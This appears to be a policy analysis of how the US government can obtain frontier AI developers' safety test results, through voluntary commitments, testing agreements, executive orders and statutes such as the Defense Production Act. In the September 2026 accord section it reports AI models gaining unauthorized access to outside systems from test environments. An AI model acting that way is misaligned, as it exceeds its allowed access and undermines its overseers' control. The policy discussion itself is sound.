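| Publishes safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-teams for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they gave the government information the public did not have. They earned that point through testing agreements they signed in 2024, a year after the commitments.

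Securing model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, which Wang and colleagues give as 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results. It ranks last on either figure. The figures differ because Palantir's score is zero in the text but full marks in the tables.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish evidence of what they did only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. For example, the researchers found no public evidence that OpenAI had a program for detecting insider threats. In February 2025, after their cutoff, OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments" in safeguards against insiders. The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

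Some of the high scores are also misleading. The highest average, 92 percent, was for identifying AI-generated content, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. And a company could earn a point for something it would have done anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The scores don't show whether the members took the commitments more seriously or were already testing their models and publishing reports.

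An earlier inquiry summarized by Wang and colleagues had similar results. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä, reporting for MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet their commitments, and six replied. She found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Even if every company privately kept its word, an official relying on the commitments in 2024 would have received safety evaluations from about a third of the signatories, in whatever form each one chose.

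### Testing agreements with NIST

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. This was a much better arrangement for the government than the 2023 commitments, because officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's report of the tests it chose to run.

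The Trump administration kept the arrangement but renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated the two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow developers to provide models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI can then find out what a model can do, as well as what the public version refuses to do.

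OpenAI has described some results of its work with CAISI and the British government's AI security institute. They jointly red-teamed its safeguards against biological misuse, tested its products for security flaws and reported the flaws quickly so that OpenAI could fix them. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can make a product safer, but because OpenAI chose the examples, it is weaker evidence about what happens when the two sides disagree.

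The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. For about twenty months, the announced agreements covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. The May 2026 announcement raised the number of companies to five, but Meta and Amazon were not among them. The agreements also give CAISI access to models but no power to delay a release, so a company that learns of a serious flaw can still release the model.

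### Early access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Tom's Hardware reports that the earlier draft had a 90-day review period. The Next Web also describes that review as mandatory, but other outlets mention only the longer period, so it is unclear whether Trump rejected a compulsory system or a slower voluntary one.

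Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

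Many press reports shortened this to 30 days before release. The order's wording is more favorable to the government in one way, because trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, may receive a model well before the public does. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that offers three days is still within the framework.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The developer in the earlier example, whose model could provide too much information about viruses, would have no reason to use this process unless the model was also good at hacking. CAISI could still test the model for biological risks if it had its own agreement with the developer.

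Under section 3(c) of the order, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, and the order contains no penalty for a company that doesn't take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. But TechTarget (2026) doubts that the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

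Outsiders cannot easily judge which of these worries is right, because the administration kept the framework confidential. On 9 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in a letter urging Trump to publish it. Some secrecy makes sense, since hostile states could learn from a published benchmark what the government can detect. But that does not explain why the terms on which companies hand over their models should also be secret.

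### The September 2026 accord

The White House returned to written promises on 29 September 2026, when Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

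The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models. They would monitor capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, watching for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that hack into systems. An internal team would check that the controls worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also check them. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from both and make sure the company fixed any problems.

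The accord improves in some respects on the 2023 commitments, which asked for outside experts to attack a model but not for anyone to audit the company's safety controls, and gave directors no role. The accord also covers training, when a dangerous model may already exist inside the company. But the auditor reports to the board, so the government still has to ask for the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its auditor and, to a large extent, how its models are tested.

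Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable, for instance through a transparency report six months after signing. None of the four layers includes such a report. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the document allows for the measures to become law later. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Section 708 of the DPA can protect this kind of cooperation among competitors from antitrust claims under certain conditions.

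### How far an official can rely on agreement

| Arrangement | What the government got | What happened if a company declined |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON test, 2023 | A public report, with no results by company | Nothing; the public did not test its model there |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Promises, and public safety evaluations from some signatories | No penalty; Apple signed a year after the first group |
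| NIST agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Access to models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | No legal penalty; NIST had no assured access before release |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | An offer of up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber abilities | No penalty in the order; the effect on federal contracts is unclear |
| White House accord, 2026 | Promises of internal controls and outside audits, but no right to the results | No legal penalty; Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six signatories |

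The clearest advantage of an agreement is speed. The July 2023 commitments came eleven weeks after the White House announced the DEF CON test. Congress was still considering in July 2026 whether to require testing before release.

Agreements can also secure help that is difficult to compel. A legal demand can produce documents, but good testing needs engineers who will explain how a model works, supply a version without safeguards and fix the problems testers find. A company that fears punishment for a bad result has reason to answer narrowly and have lawyers review its answers. When nobody yet knows the best way to test a model, as NIST admitted in 2023, it helps if both sides can experiment.

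Voluntary arrangements have also lasted better than one might expect. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, he did not cancel the 2023 commitments, and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in revised form. A new president had little reason to oppose arrangements that companies had accepted and that placed little burden on them.

The main objection to relying on voluntary agreements is that a company can easily refuse or limit them. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and a competitor plans to release a similar model next month. The government needs the results most then, but the company also has the strongest reason to withhold them. It can decline to sign, offer access for only a few days, or provide only a version with its safeguards in place. Agreements therefore work best with companies that were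 already willing to cooperate, and officials learn least about the others. This argument is based on incentives, not a recorded case, but such cases would be difficult to record because a company that withholds a bad result does not announce it.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that companies are not free to refuse a government request. An administration can award contracts, open investigations and restrict exports, so a company may agree to "voluntary" testing because it fears for its other business. The Congressional Research Service refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, without naming the legal authority for this, and earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had threatened to use the DPA against the same company. A statute sets out what officials may demand, and a court can stop them if they demand more. A company that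 gives in to an informal threat has no order to challenge, and other companies cannot tell what the rule is.

Both worries can be justified at once because they concern different companies. Informal pressure is strongest against developers that depend on federal contracts or permissions, whether or not their models are dangerous, while a developer that needs nothing from the government can refuse.

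## Choosing a legal power to compel reports

Suppose an American developer has finished biological red-teaming of its next model on its own servers and refuses to share the results. It plans to release the model in 60 days. A Commerce Department official who wants the results needs a statute that obliges the company to hand them over.

In October 2023 the Biden administration chose to compel reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president demand information from firms. It could also have tried using its powers over foreign transactions, exports, federal contracts or unfair business practices. Each applies to some AI developers in some circumstances.

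### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president regulate transactions with a foreign element during a declared national emergency. Presidents use it often, mainly for economic sanctions. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2021 count in which it was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared under a 1976 law.

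The act's text, in the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, sets two conditions for using its powers. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president must declare a separate emergency for each threat. The president can then investigate, regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

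Section 1702(a)(2) is the useful part for an official who wants information. It lets the president require "any person" to report on such a transaction under oath, before, during or after it, and to produce the related records. The person need not be foreign. An American developer that plans to sell subscriptions in Europe would have foreign customers, so the president could try to demand a report before the first foreign sale. Bullock and colleagues suggest going further and requiring American developers to undergo safety evaluations before they sell access to an AI service abroad.

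This power is a poor fit for the 60-day request. The president would have to declare that the threat of an AI-assisted biological attack comes substantially from abroad. That is arguable, because foreign terrorists and hostile states might misuse the model, but the model is American and the attacker might be too. Signing the declaration would take a day. The company could then object that it ran the tests in the United States for its own purposes, and that they are not part of any foreign transaction. Its objection would be stronger if it first released the model only in the United States, although a foreign shareholder might give the president another foreign interest to rely on.

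Congress also denied the president any power under IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. The act's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. Bullock and colleagues consider it unsettled whether sending a model's weights abroad falls under this exception. If it does, the president could not require a safety test before a company sells weights to foreigners. The president might still be able to demand only a report, because that leaves the company free to export, but the company would argue that a compulsory report regulates the export indirectly. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on tariffs under IEEPA also bears on how broadly a court would read the act.

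The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### The rule on foreign cloud customers

Two presidents have used IEEPA to seek information about who rents American computers, and the second extended the effort to AI training. Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, relying on a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015. Trump explained in the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) that foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. He gave the Commerce Department 180 days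 to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

The deadline passed in July 2021. In September the department published an advance notice, a request for ideas that comes before a draft rule, and received 21 comments. It had still not proposed a rule by October 2023. Under Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed that month, cloud providers would also have to report any foreign customer who used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

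The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls and DPA industry surveys, published a draft on 29 January 2024, two and a half years after Trump's deadline. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require a provider to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The provider would then verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who controlled a customer company or owned at least 25 percent of it. The secretary of commerce would decide which models were large and capable enough to report, perhaps by setting a compute threshold, the amount of calculation used in training above which the duty applies.

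BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule. Even if it had issued that rule on the day comments closed, providers might have had until April 2025 to comply, more than four years after Trump signed the first order. But BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule or withdrawn the draft. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

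By then Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained Biden's instruction to collect reports on AI training. The identity checks still had a legal basis because Trump's 2021 order and the emergency both remained in effect. The president told Congress, in a message printed as *House Document 119-13*, that malicious cyber activities continued to pose "an unusual and extraordinary threat".

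Bullock and colleagues note that this use of IEEPA was much less controversial than Biden's use of the DPA. The likely reasons they give are that presidents have more freedom to act alone in foreign matters, Trump had set the precedent, and both parties wanted to keep advanced AI from China. The rule was evidently slow despite this political agreement. The draft would not have helped with the 60-day request either, because the developer is American and owns its servers, so no provider would report it. Even for a foreign developer, the 2023 order required providers to report only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, although Commerce could have added further questions to the rule.

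### Export controls

BIS has more direct power over AI companies through the Export Administration Regulations. It keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, including software and technical data, that companies need a licence to send to some or all foreign countries. Showing a listed item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and so can posting unpublished data on the internet.

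Other controls depend on what the recipient will do with an item, whether or not BIS has listed it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows or has reason to suspect that the item will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. American companies and individuals also need a licence to "support" such work, and BIS defines support to include any service they know may assist it.

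These powers can take effect very quickly. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular activity now requires a licence. BIS sent one to the chip designer Nvidia on 26 August 2022, and Nvidia immediately needed a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia. BIS believed there was a risk that the chips would go to military uses. It had not published a draft or taken comments before sending the letter.

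BIS can issue general rules almost as fast. In November 2026 it announced new limits on the use of American AI chips in overseas data centers, and they became binding three days later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns companies that the comment period does not delay compliance. Yet the same bureau left the cloud-customer rule unfinished for years, which suggests that speed depends more on the statute and the administration's priorities than on the agency.

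BIS could therefore try sending the developer a letter saying that giving foreign users access to the model requires a licence, because the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could then ask for the red-teaming results before deciding on the application. A company planning a worldwide release in 60 days would feel pressure to provide them.

But BIS would first need some reason to think that the model was dangerous, and the best evidence would be the test results it was trying to obtain. The company could also release the model only to Americans and apply for the licence later. And it is unclear whether letting a foreign user type questions into a model counts as an export. BIS long advised cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. A developer could similarly argue that its foreign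 users receive only answers, while the model stays on a server in the United States.

Export controls generally do not apply if the company plans to publish the model's weights. The regulations exclude software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which keeps BIS out of most disputes about free speech. The exclusion is odd from a safety perspective, because a developer might need a licence to send a secret model to one foreign partner but not to publish the same model online for everyone.

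BIS briefly put frontier models on its list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued a rule restricting exports of AI chips and the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with parts of it, and BIS officials were told not to enforce it. The formal repeal took another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights from the list.

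Even that control would not have covered the developer's tests, because export law governs transfers. A company that trains and tests a model on American servers, with American staff, has exported nothing. BIS has no licence to refuse, and so no leverage, until the company wants to send the model abroad or show it to a foreigner. By then the dangerous model already exists, and someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company.

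The November 2026 rule shows how far BIS will stretch its authority over transfers. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about whether the export statute permits this, since BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. BIS claims that its rules have prohibited the practice since 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. The rule also exempts some American companies from licensing if they file monthly reports. So export controls can produce regular reports, but these come from companies moving chips and don't cover developers' safety tests.

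The export statute's penalties resemble those of IEEPA. A willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, before adjusting for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting, which could hurt a chip company more than the fine.

### Conditions in federal contracts

The federal government can also require developers to report safety results as a condition of buying from them. The Procurement Act lets the president set purchasing policy for all agencies by executive order. Courts have generally upheld such orders if they have a "reasonably close nexus" to the act's purpose of economical and efficient purchasing. Bullock and colleagues describe this test as lenient and expect that an order putting safety conditions in all AI-related contracts would pass it.

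They may be slightly too confident. In 2022 and 2023, three federal appeals courts kept Biden from enforcing a requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, while a fourth sided with him. A condition on the safety of software the government is buying is much closer to ordinary purchasing than a condition on workers' health. The connection to purchasing weakens if the government demands test results for a model it has no plans to buy.

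The government could require reports through a contract clause. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases, already prescribes clauses that have little to do with price. Companies that sell refrigerators and air conditioners to the government, for example, have to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals. A comparable clause could require AI contractors to submit the results of dangerous-capability tests before releasing a new model. It could go further than a reporting law by requiring contractors to run the tests, or by forbidding release until an outside expert had reviewed them.

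A contractor that breaks such a clause can lose the contract and, in serious cases, its eligibility for new ones. If it knowingly makes a false claim about its compliance to get paid, the government can sue for three times the government's losses.

If a developer is negotiating a contract with an agency, the agency can require the biological test results as a condition of signing and may have them within days. A developer that already has a contract without such a clause can usually refuse to add one. Amending the government-wide purchasing rules involves publishing a draft and taking public comments, which would take far longer than 60 days.

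A developer without federal contracts can ignore these conditions. Bullock and colleagues propose to narrow this gap by forbidding contractors to do business with companies that don't meet them. They call this a novel and aggressive use of the power but think it would probably survive in court. It could be effective because most frontier developers depend on a large cloud company for computing power or sales, and these cloud companies want federal business. It would also make companies such as Amazon and Microsoft responsible for policing the safety practices of their customers and competitors.

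Presidents have less freedom to attach conditions to grants, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend. Biden nevertheless used research funding to address biological risk in Executive Order 14110, which led to an April 2024 framework that encourages makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. Recipients of federal research funds were to follow the framework. Screening may make a pathogen harder to build, but it gives the government no information about what people can learn from an AI model.

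### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a developer with no foreign customers or federal contracts. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The developer in the example has said nothing about its biological tests, so deception is hard to allege. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

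An epidemic would be a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, but the FTC would have more trouble proving that releasing this model was likely to cause one. A judge might not call an attack likely if the model raised its yearly chance by only 1 in 10,000, as in the invented figures used earlier. Even a judge who did would have to weigh that risk against the model's value to everyone who uses it for ordinary work. The FTC could hardly argue either point without the company's test results.

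The FTC can demand documents once it opens an investigation, and ask a court to enforce the demand. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI, with questions about data security and false statements about real people. The FTC was therefore already asking a frontier developer about the risks of its products before Biden signed his executive order on AI, though its stated concerns were traditional consumer protection issues.

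Bullock and colleagues see a possible model in the FTC's campaign on data security. Congress had passed no general law that told companies how to protect customers' data, but the FTC argued that careless security was an unfair practice and sued one company after another. Most settled, agreeing to adopt particular security measures and accept outside audits. In several cases over illegally collected data, the companies also had to delete the AI models they had built with it. The FTC could similarly argue that releasing a frontier model without proper safety testing is unfair, and seek settlements that require tests and audits.

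Such a campaign would take years. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham over data breaches in June 2012 and settled in December 2015, after an appeals court had confirmed that the FTC could treat poor security as an unfair practice. A first violation of section 5 usually leads to an order to change the practice, and large fines come only if the company then violates that order. In 2023, those fines could exceed $50,000 per violation. Bullock and colleagues also report the view that section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally handled.

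Section 6(b) of the same act is a better match for the 60-day request. It lets the FTC study an industry by ordering companies to answer written questions, including questions about confidential business matters. The FTC does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. It normally needs OMB approval to put the same questions to ten or more companies, but there are few enough frontier developers that it could stay below that number.

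In January 2024, the FTC used section 6(b) to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The companies had 45 days to respond, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025. The study was about competition, but the FTC could have sent the same companies the same kind of order with questions about biological tests. An official would not need to wait for the published report, because the companies would answer first.

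The schedule is still tight. If the FTC sent its order today and allowed 45 days, the answers would arrive 15 days before the model's release. But a company could deliberately miss the deadline. Under the FTC Act, daily fines begin only when a failure to file has continued for 30 days after a notice of default, so the first fine would come on about day 75, two weeks after the release. The statute sets the fine at $100 a day, which inflation adjustments have raised only to hundreds of dollars. The FTC can also ask a court to order compliance, which is a more serious threat, but that takes time too.

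The Commerce Department official would also have to persuade the FTC to act. In 2023 the law treated the FTC as an independent agency whose commissioners the president could remove only for cause, so the White House could not direct it to send the order. The FTC's staff know advertising and mergers well but have little experience with pathogens.

### Remote possibilities

Bullock and colleagues examined several other laws, none of which is well suited to compelling tests and reports. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of certain devices that emit radio waves during war or national emergency. These may include some computers, but no president has used the section this way, and seizing a server would be an extreme way to obtain a report. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover biology, and it restricts the disclosure of nuclear weapons data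 rather than compelling disclosure. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the act as a precedent for a future system of classifying AI research, and conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could restrict the release of models. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can examine a developer only when a foreigner invests in it. The laws against biological weapons punish people who knowingly help to make them, so they would not apply to a developer that hopes its model is safe.

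### Comparing the powers

Section 6(b) and section 705 of the DPA are the most promising for this request. Under either one, the government can question an American company about what it does at home, without a suspected violation, an export or a contract. The DPA has two advantages over section 6(b). Presidents had already delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department, so the official would not need an independent agency to cooperate. The DPA's purpose is also national defense, and that is a more natural reason than consumer protection for asking about biological weapons.

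| Power | Whom it reaches | What triggers it | How long it takes | Penalty | Would it produce the results within 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Anyone under US jurisdiction, for dealings with a foreign interest | A declared emergency over a threat substantially from abroad | A day to declare; BIS had no final cloud rule after four years | $250,000 or twice the transaction; up to $1 million and 20 years in prison if willful | Doubtful, because domestic tests are not a foreign transaction |
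| Export controls | Exporters, and Americans who support foreign weapons work | A transfer abroad or to a foreign national, or support for a weapons project | Immediate by letter | $300,000 or twice the transaction; up to $1 million and 20 years in prison if willful | Only if the company needs a licence for a foreign release; generally not if it publishes the weights |
| Procurement conditions | Companies that want federal contracts | Signing a contract with the clause | Days in a new contract; much longer for a government-wide clause | Loss of the contract; triple damages for false claims | Yes, if the company is negotiating a contract now |
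| FTC section 5 | Most companies | A suspected unfair or deceptive practice | Weeks for a demand for documents; years for a case | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each violation of it | Possibly, through an investigation, but the theory of unfairness is weak |
| FTC section 6(b) | Most companies | A decision by the FTC to study the industry | 45 days to answer in the 2024 AI study | $100 a day before inflation, after a 30-day delay; a court order | Possibly, if the FTC acts at once and the company cooperates |
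| DPA section 705 | Any person or company with information needed to administer the act | A need for information related to national defense; no emergency required | About 90 days from Biden's order to the first demands | Up to $10,000 and one year in prison if willful | Probably, if Commerce sends its demand promptly and no court blocks it |

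## How the Defense Production Act compels information

The DPA is best known for helping presidents get goods made or delivered. Trump and Biden both used it to obtain medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production. Section 705, a less famous part of the act, lets the president demand information from a company, such as an AI developer's biological test results, without ordering the company to make or sell anything.

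### What survives of the 1950 act

President Truman signed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, traces it to statutes used to direct American industry during the Second World War, and writes that its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. Congress has since renewed it more than 50 times, often with changes.

The act originally had seven titles, four of which Congress repealed in 2009 (U.S. Code, 2023). The repealed titles included long-dormant powers to requisition property and control wages and prices. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make a company perform a government contract before its other work. Title III lets the government offer loans, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production. Title VII contains the act's definitions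 and other powers, including those in section 705 on information and section 708 on agreements among companies.

All these powers serve the "national defense", so the definition of that phrase limits what the president can do with them. The U.S. Code now defines it to include "programs for military and energy production or construction" and many other things, most of which Congress added one at a time.

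| Year | How Congress changed the definition |
|---|---|
| 1953 | Added construction, military assistance to foreign nations, and stockpiling |
| 1970 | Added space |
| 1992 | Rewrote the act's whole section of definitions |
| 1994 | Added emergency preparedness under the federal disaster-relief law |
| 2003 | Added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Added homeland security, and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

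The 2009 change matters most to an official worried about biological weapons, because the act defines homeland security to include efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States and make the country less vulnerable to them. The 2003 change is more useful for obtaining the results of cyber tests, because critical infrastructure includes computer systems vital to the country.

A developer could still object that the definition covers "programs" for these purposes, and that a chatbot for students and programmers is not a homeland security program. The official would reply that the program is the government's own effort to prevent terrorism, which the test results would inform. The official could also argue that the testing falls under "any directly related activity", the phrase that ends the definition.

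### Section 705, clause by clause

Section 705 appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It entitles the president to obtain information from "any person", which the act defines to include individuals, companies, associations and state governments. The person need not have a defense contract, so section 705 applies even to developers with no federal customers, which could ignore the procurement conditions described earlier. It also applies to developers organized as nonprofits or university laboratories.

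The president can demand existing information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony, all "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation suits a continuing duty on a group of companies, while a subpoena suits a single demand on one of them. "Otherwise" can cover letters and questionnaires.

Section 705 lets the government require companies to keep records, so it could order a company that has kept few records of its safety tests to keep proper ones from then on. But the section does not expressly let the government make a company run a test, so a developer that had never tested for biological risks could truthfully report that it had no results.

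Information sought under section 705 must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the act. "Appropriate" and "in his discretion" give the president broad latitude, and a judge would probably hesitate to second-guess a president who relied on them. But the information must help enforce or administer the DPA itself, so the president cannot use section 705 merely because the answers would be good to know. Asking a chipmaker how many chips it could supply in a war plainly helps the government with Title I orders and Title III loans. Asking an AI developer whether its model can help an amateur grow a virus has a less obvious connection to the act, and lawyers disagree about whether section 705 allows it.

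Congress's *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* (2003) added a sentence confirming that the president may use section 705 to study how well American industry could meet the country's defense needs. Congress titled the change "clarification", which suggests it thought the president already had this authority. The added sentence helps the government because a study can be worthwhile even when no order or loan is expected.

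Section 705 requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that, before the government demands information, a competent official has defined the inquiry's scope and purpose, and no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. These conditions guard against open-ended inquiries and duplicate requests. In 2023 an AI developer would have had little basis to object under the second condition, since no agency held its test results. After NIST began testing models by agreement in 2024, a developer could argue that BIS should first ask NIST, which is also part of the Commerce Department. BIS could still demand results that NIST didn't have, such as tests of a version NIST had never seen.

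If a company disobeys a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Under section 706, the government can also seek an injunction against a company that is "about to" violate the act, so it does not always have to wait for a missed deadline. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992, but $10,000 is still trivial for a frontier developer. Prison for executives and contempt sanctions against the company would be stronger deterrents.

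The Act also gives the company some protections. It can usually keep original documents at its offices if it sends a copy and certifies under oath that the copy is accurate. Anyone who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. Confidentiality is the most valuable protection. If the company requests confidential treatment, or the president considers the information confidential, nobody may publish or disclose it unless the president determines that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

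Section 705 doesn't mention an emergency, so the president can use it to demand information in peacetime. IEEPA, by contrast, requires him to declare an emergency and trace the threat to a foreign source. The peacetime power fits the DPA's stated policy that defense agencies should assess American industry continuously, in peace as well as in emergencies. Critics may be right that AI did not present a national emergency in 2023, but the president didn't need one to use section 705.

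### A BIS survey from request to report

Presidents have delegated the routine work. In Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Civilian personnel*, President Obama told the secretary of commerce to analyze whether American industry could support the national defense. He also delegated most of the president's Title VII powers to the agencies that carry out DPA work. The Bureau of Industry and Security does the industry studies for Commerce, and said in a letter to companies that it had done more than 60 surveys and assessments since 1986.

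The wording of Obama's order gives a company slight grounds to resist. The order lists the parts of the DPA program for which agencies may use subpoenas, and industry analyses appear in a different part of the order. BIS can answer that the powers Obama delegated "shall include" those on the list, which suggests there may be others. A president could remove the doubt with one sentence in a new order.

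The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its survey procedure in a 2015 regulation, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (15 CFR part 702). A 2024 survey of computer chips shows how the procedure works.

The chip survey grew out of an earlier one. In the same defense act that required NIST to write its AI framework, Congress told Commerce to conduct a mandatory survey of the American microelectronics industry under section 705. Commerce released its report in December 2023, and the findings led the secretary of commerce to request a second study, on mature-node or legacy chips made in China. These older types of chips are less advanced than the ones that train AI models, but American companies use them in critical industries and in products for the government.

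BIS then had to settle the survey's scope and purpose, which the regulation requires before it can send out a questionnaire. It wanted to know how American companies were buying legacy chips and how much they knew about where the chips came from. The regulation also requires BIS to first make sure that the questions fall within its DPA authority and don't duplicate good data the government already has. A survey of this kind also needs OMB approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

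In January 2024 BIS sent its questions to a representative sample of American industry. BIS normally sends a survey with a letter explaining the study's purpose, how it will help the government and how BIS will protect the answers. The questions usually concern a company's business. For example, its questionnaire for the wider microelectronics industry had sections on suppliers, employment, finances, research spending and technology transfers. Someone with authority at the company must certify that the answers are complete and correct.

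The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a separate deadline in each letter. A company has not complied if it answers evasively, for example by sending only totals when BIS asked for specific figures. The duty to answer also overrides private nondisclosure agreements. This would matter in AI safety, where a developer may have agreed to keep an outside testing firm's methods secret.

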